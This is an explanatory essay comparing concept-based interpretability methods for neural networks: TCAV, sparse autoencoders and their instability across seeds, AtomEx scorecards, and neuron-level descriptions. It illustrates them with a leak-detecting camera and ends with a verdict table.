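Temperature means the same thing in every record from the chemical plant, so a program can rank its importance or plot its effect. Pixels don't have fixed meanings like this. Suppose the plant also has a moving camera and a second network that detects leaks in its pictures. The top left pixel may show a pipe in one picture and the sky in the next, so the engineers would learn almost nothing from its average importance over thousands of pictures. The meaning of a word can also vary in networks that process text. "Steam" in a maintenance note may refer to a leak or to a cleaning method, and the network has to use the surrounding words to distinguish them.

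A global explanation of such a network needs larger elements that recur across inputs, such as "cloud of steam" or "rusty joint". Concept-based methods search for them in the network's activations, the numbers its units produce for each input. Researchers treat the activations of one layer as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. People can supply a concept for a program to look for in this space, or a program can propose concepts for people to name.

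### Testing a concept that people supply

The best-known test of a supplied concept is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which dates from 2018. For the leak camera, it would work like this:

1. Collect some pictures with steam and some without.
2. Run the network on them and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights form the concept activation vector, a direction that points from "no steam" towards "steam".
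4. For each picture of a leak, calculate whether a small step in this direction would raise the network's leak score.
5. Report the share of pictures for which it would.

In symbols,

TCAV score = share of leak pictures x for which ∇h(a(x)) · v > 0

where a(x) is the list of activations, h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a leak score, and v is the concept's direction. A score of 0.9 means that more "steam" would raise the leak score in nine pictures out of ten. It does not say by how much, so a strong effect and a negligible one can get the same TCAV score. Even a meaningless direction gets some score, which is why users should compare the result with directions made from random pictures.

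The result also depends on the method used to calculate the direction. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) compared three methods for concepts such as "wheel" in two object-detection networks, and found major differences in how the networks used the resulting directions on individual images. One was TCAV's linear classifier. Another, PatCAV, measures how much each unit's activation varies with the presence of the concept.

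The classifier's direction and PatCAV's can produce opposite TCAV scores, even in a layer with two units. Suppose unit 1 responds to steam plus brightness, and unit 2 to brightness alone. The classifier can detect steam perfectly by subtracting unit 2 from unit 1, so its direction is (1, −1). PatCAV gives (1, 0), because only unit 1 varies with steam. If the leak score is unit 1 plus twice unit 2, a step along the classifier's direction changes it by 1 − 2 = −1, and a step along PatCAV's changes it by +1. The TCAV score for steam would therefore be 0 with the classifier's direction and 1 with PatCAV's. PatCAV is right here, since real steam would raise unit 1 and not change unit 2.

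TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. If the leak network relied on warning signs that workers put up near damaged pipes, the engineers would find out only if they thought to test for signs.

### Letting a program find the concepts

One way to search for unknown concepts is to cut pictures into pieces and group the pieces that produce similar activations. Each group is a candidate concept, and a person looks at its pieces and names it. Other programs factorise the activations. CRAFT, for example, puts the activations of many pieces in a table A and approximates it as

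A ≈ U · W

where no entry of U or W is negative. Each row of W is a concept, and each row of U records how much of every concept one piece contains.

For language models, many researchers use sparse autoencoders. Anthropic (2023) gave the usual reason for not reading the network's own units, or neurons, which is that many respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations a in terms of a much larger dictionary of features:

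a ≈ b + Σ z_i · d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, z_i is its strength and b is a constant. Training makes the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. To keep them at zero, some autoencoders penalize the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty), and others, called TopK, keep only the k largest. People or language models then describe each feature from the texts that activate it.

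### Coverage of new images

Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, measured the coverage of explanations made of named parts. For photographs of birds and cars, people marked the parts in 15 percent of the images, and a program transferred the labels to similar-looking images. The rest of the method has three steps:

1. For each image, find small sets of regions that preserve at least 90 percent of the network's score for the correct class when everything else is blurred.
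2. Replace the regions with the names of their parts, such as "head, wing and beak".
3. Choose sets one at a time, as CFIRE chooses its boxes, until they cover as many images as possible.

The last step can continue until the rules cover every image used to build them, so coverage of those images proves little. Rathore and Tadepalli therefore built the rules from 70 percent of the images and measured coverage on the rest. They also tried rules about position, such as "head above body", which covered more of the bird and car images than lists of parts did, but fewer of the images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Rules may cover more images partly because they are vaguer, since "head above body" applies whether or not the network also needed the tail.

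The part names add further errors. On a set of images with known parts, the transferred names were correct for 84 percent of regions on average. If errors were independent, all three names in a three-part rule would be correct only about 60 percent of the time.

Rathore and Tadepalli point out that their rules are not surrogates, because the same rule can hold for several classes. "Head, wing and beak" may be enough for the network to recognise a bee-eater, but an albatross also has all three. The rules can therefore cover every bee-eater without explaining why the network does not classify other birds as bee-eaters.

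### A scorecard for beagles and school buses

Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, built explanations that do predict rejections. They explained one class at a time for an image classifier that they left unchanged. Their program sorts small patches of each image into groups with similar activations, using a flexible surrogate that learns to imitate the classifier's yes-or-no decisions. It then replaces the surrogate with a scorecard, on which a group earns points if it fills enough of the picture. This is the card for beagles, applied to a beagle and to a black dog of another kind:

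| Group | Share of picture needed | Points | Beagle | Black dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the head | 0.64% | 5 | 5.23% | 0.03% |
| Paws and legs | 0.86% | 2 | 1.34% | 0.13% |
| Muzzle and face | 4.82% | 2 | 4.21% | 0.19% |
| Ears | 0.67% | 2 | 4.66% | 10.84% |
| Neck and back | 1.28% | 2 | 4.62% | 1.28% |
| Total points (6 needed) | | | 11 | 4 |

Across 20 randomly chosen classes, the cards had a fidelity of 98.4 percent. This figure averages the agreement on images that the classifier accepts and on images that it rejects, so a card that rejected everything would get only 50 percent. But most of the rejected images were easy cases, because they came from all over ImageNet. On images from the five classes most similar to the target, the cards rejected only 62 percent of those that the classifier rejected. For beagles the figure was 16 percent, which rose to 31 percent with a version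 of the card that can also subtract points.

The cards also did poorly when Tredowicz and colleagues altered the images. Replacing all the regions that count towards a class changed the classifier's decision about 70 percentage points more often than replacing an area of the same shape elsewhere, so the regions do affect the decision. But when the researchers replaced one group at a time, the surrogate matched only 2 to 4 percent of the resulting changes in the classifier's decision, and the card rarely matched them either. An engineer could use the card to find out which regions affect the classifier's decision, but not to predict what the decision would be if part of the image were missing.

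Fidelity was lower on ultrasound videos of newborns' hearts, where the cards agreed with the networks on 83 to 92 percent of samples, even though these cards could subtract points.

People also found the cards hard to use, even though they are short. After studying a card and six solved examples for each of three classes, participants predicted the classifier's answers for 24 new photographs and were right 60.4 percent of the time. When the card led to a different answer from the classifier's, they were right only 30 percent of the time, because they followed the card.

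Tredowicz and colleagues ran the program with three seeds on two of these classes. They compared which regions counted towards the class and how the program divided them into parts:

| | Beagle | School bus |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the surrogate, by seed | 99.4%, 99.5%, 98.8% | 99.8%, 99.7%, 97.2% |
| Jaccard similarity of the regions | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| The same for two unrelated images of the class | 0.16 | 0.17 |
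| Shared pixels that fall in matching parts | 73% | 87% |
| The same for two unrelated images of the class | 29% | 35% |

All three runs divided a school bus into nearly the same parts: the roof, the rows of windows, the lower body and the wheels. For beagles, one run had a group for the muzzle that another run lacked, although the two had almost equal fidelity. The third run had a group of its own that included specks of grass.

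The experiment used the same classifier every time, so differences between networks cannot explain why the parts differed. For the same reason, it does not show whether the school-bus parts would reappear if someone retrained the classifier.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Sparse autoencoders vary more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of them on the same language model with the same data in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's seed. They then matched the two autoencoders' features one to one so that their directions were as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if the direction used to detect it and the direction used to rebuild the activations were both matched to the same partner feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up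 to about 45 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

Dictionaries of about 32,000 features for a small model, Pythia 160M, shared only 42 percent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, the figure was 30 percent. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, about 35 percent of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

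At least one of the unshared features was meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its behaviour well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Variation between seeds is therefore a problem of completeness as much as stability. It gives engineers another reason not to treat a missing feature as proof that a hazard is absent, because a different seed might have produced that feature.

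Earlier studies had reported better results. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose note that the earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and autoencoders with an L1 penalty. In their own experiments, overlap was higher with that penalty than with TopK, increased with longer training, and decreased with larger dictionaries.

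In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. They found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. Individual unstable features matter little, but groups of them span the same few dimensions each time. The features can differ between seeds because the same dimensions can be described with different axes, just as two surveyors could correctly map one field using axes that run north and east or northeast and northwest.

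This makes the low overlap less worrying when describing the model's usual behaviour. It is less reassuring about rare behaviour, because unstable features tend to activate rarely. Most of the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues examined responded to superficial details of the text, but a feature that responds to a rare hazard could also be unstable.

Some designs are meant to make the dictionary more stable. Paulo and Belrose mention a method that trains two autoencoders together and forces them to agree. Archetypal SAE, a 2025 design for vision models, builds its directions from averages of real activations, so they depend less on the random seed. Engineers can also train several ordinary dictionaries and keep only the features that recur, but this would reduce coverage by discarding features like the one for court citations.

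### Reading the neurons instead

Neurons are part of the network, so nobody has to train a dictionary to find them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treated a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations as separate halves. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these halves had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

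Two papers from November support the main claim with different measurements. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron is active in two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, those about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and those about the Gospels. In both, it makes the model more likely to write "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

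In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a second AI model could distinguish passages that strongly activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text makes an easy comparison, like AtomEx's random images. If the second model misjudged 5 percent of each kind of passage, and a neuron activated strongly in one passage in 1,000, only about 2 percent of the passages the model picked out would strongly activate the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really do have unrelated functions.

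These results are good evidence that people can describe what most neurons do when strongly active, but they do not make a whole network easy to read. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations with only a 2.9 percent rise in the model's prediction error, but this left 320 active neurons in a typical layer for each word or piece of a word. inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

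Explanations that use a dictionary of autoencoder features may not be any shorter than explanations that use neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

Using neurons removes one source of instability. Anyone who examines the same network finds the same neurons, whatever seed they use, although two AI agents may still describe a neuron differently. But retraining gives the network new weights and so new neurons. Cammarata found that a small image network might have one neuron for cars where a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. Two networks of the same size might also divide the world into different concepts, and how often they do is an open question.

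Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's output unchanged, so neuron 12 in one network need not correspond to neuron 12 in another. To compare two networks, an evaluator would have to match their neurons by what they do, such as which inputs activate them and what they add to the output.

### Names that do not fit

A person has to name each concept, and the name may not match what the network detects. A rule such as "temperature above the limit" does not carry this risk. Tredowicz and colleagues chose the names by looking at examples, and warn that the names are only descriptive. In the beagle test, the group called "top of the head" covered almost none of the black dog's head. When the researchers compared the school-bus groups with parts that people had marked, only 49 percent of the "wheels" group lay on wheels.

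A concept supplied in advance can have the same problem. If most of the plant's pictures of steam were taken at night, TCAV's direction might represent darkness. The engineers would be wrongly reassured that the network relies on steam, when it actually raised more alarms after sunset. A hospital could make the same mistake with "fluid in the lung" if its example X-rays mostly came from one scanner. As with heat and vibration, engineers have to vary the concept separately from whatever accompanies it, for example by using pictures of steam in daylight and of dry pipes at night.

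Automatic descriptions can be wrong as well. An earlier program's description of the "John" neuron, based on what activates it, does not mention John.

### Verdict by criterion

| Criterion | Concepts that people supply | Concepts that a program finds | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Depends on how the direction is calculated | High on typical images, poor on similar classes and altered images | Good for strong activations, but mostly tested against random text |
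| Completeness | Limited to what people think of testing | A single run can miss features that another finds | All neurons are available, but some remain unexplained |
| Stability when someone repeats the explanation | Can vary with the example pictures | Good for school buses, partial for beagles, low for large dictionaries | The neurons stay the same, but their descriptions may change |
| Stability when someone retrains the network | Needs a new direction and a new test | Not tested by AtomEx or by Paulo and Belrose | An open question |
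| Readability | Good if the name fits | A card is short, but people predicted the classifier only slightly better than chance | Each description is short, but there are far too many to read |
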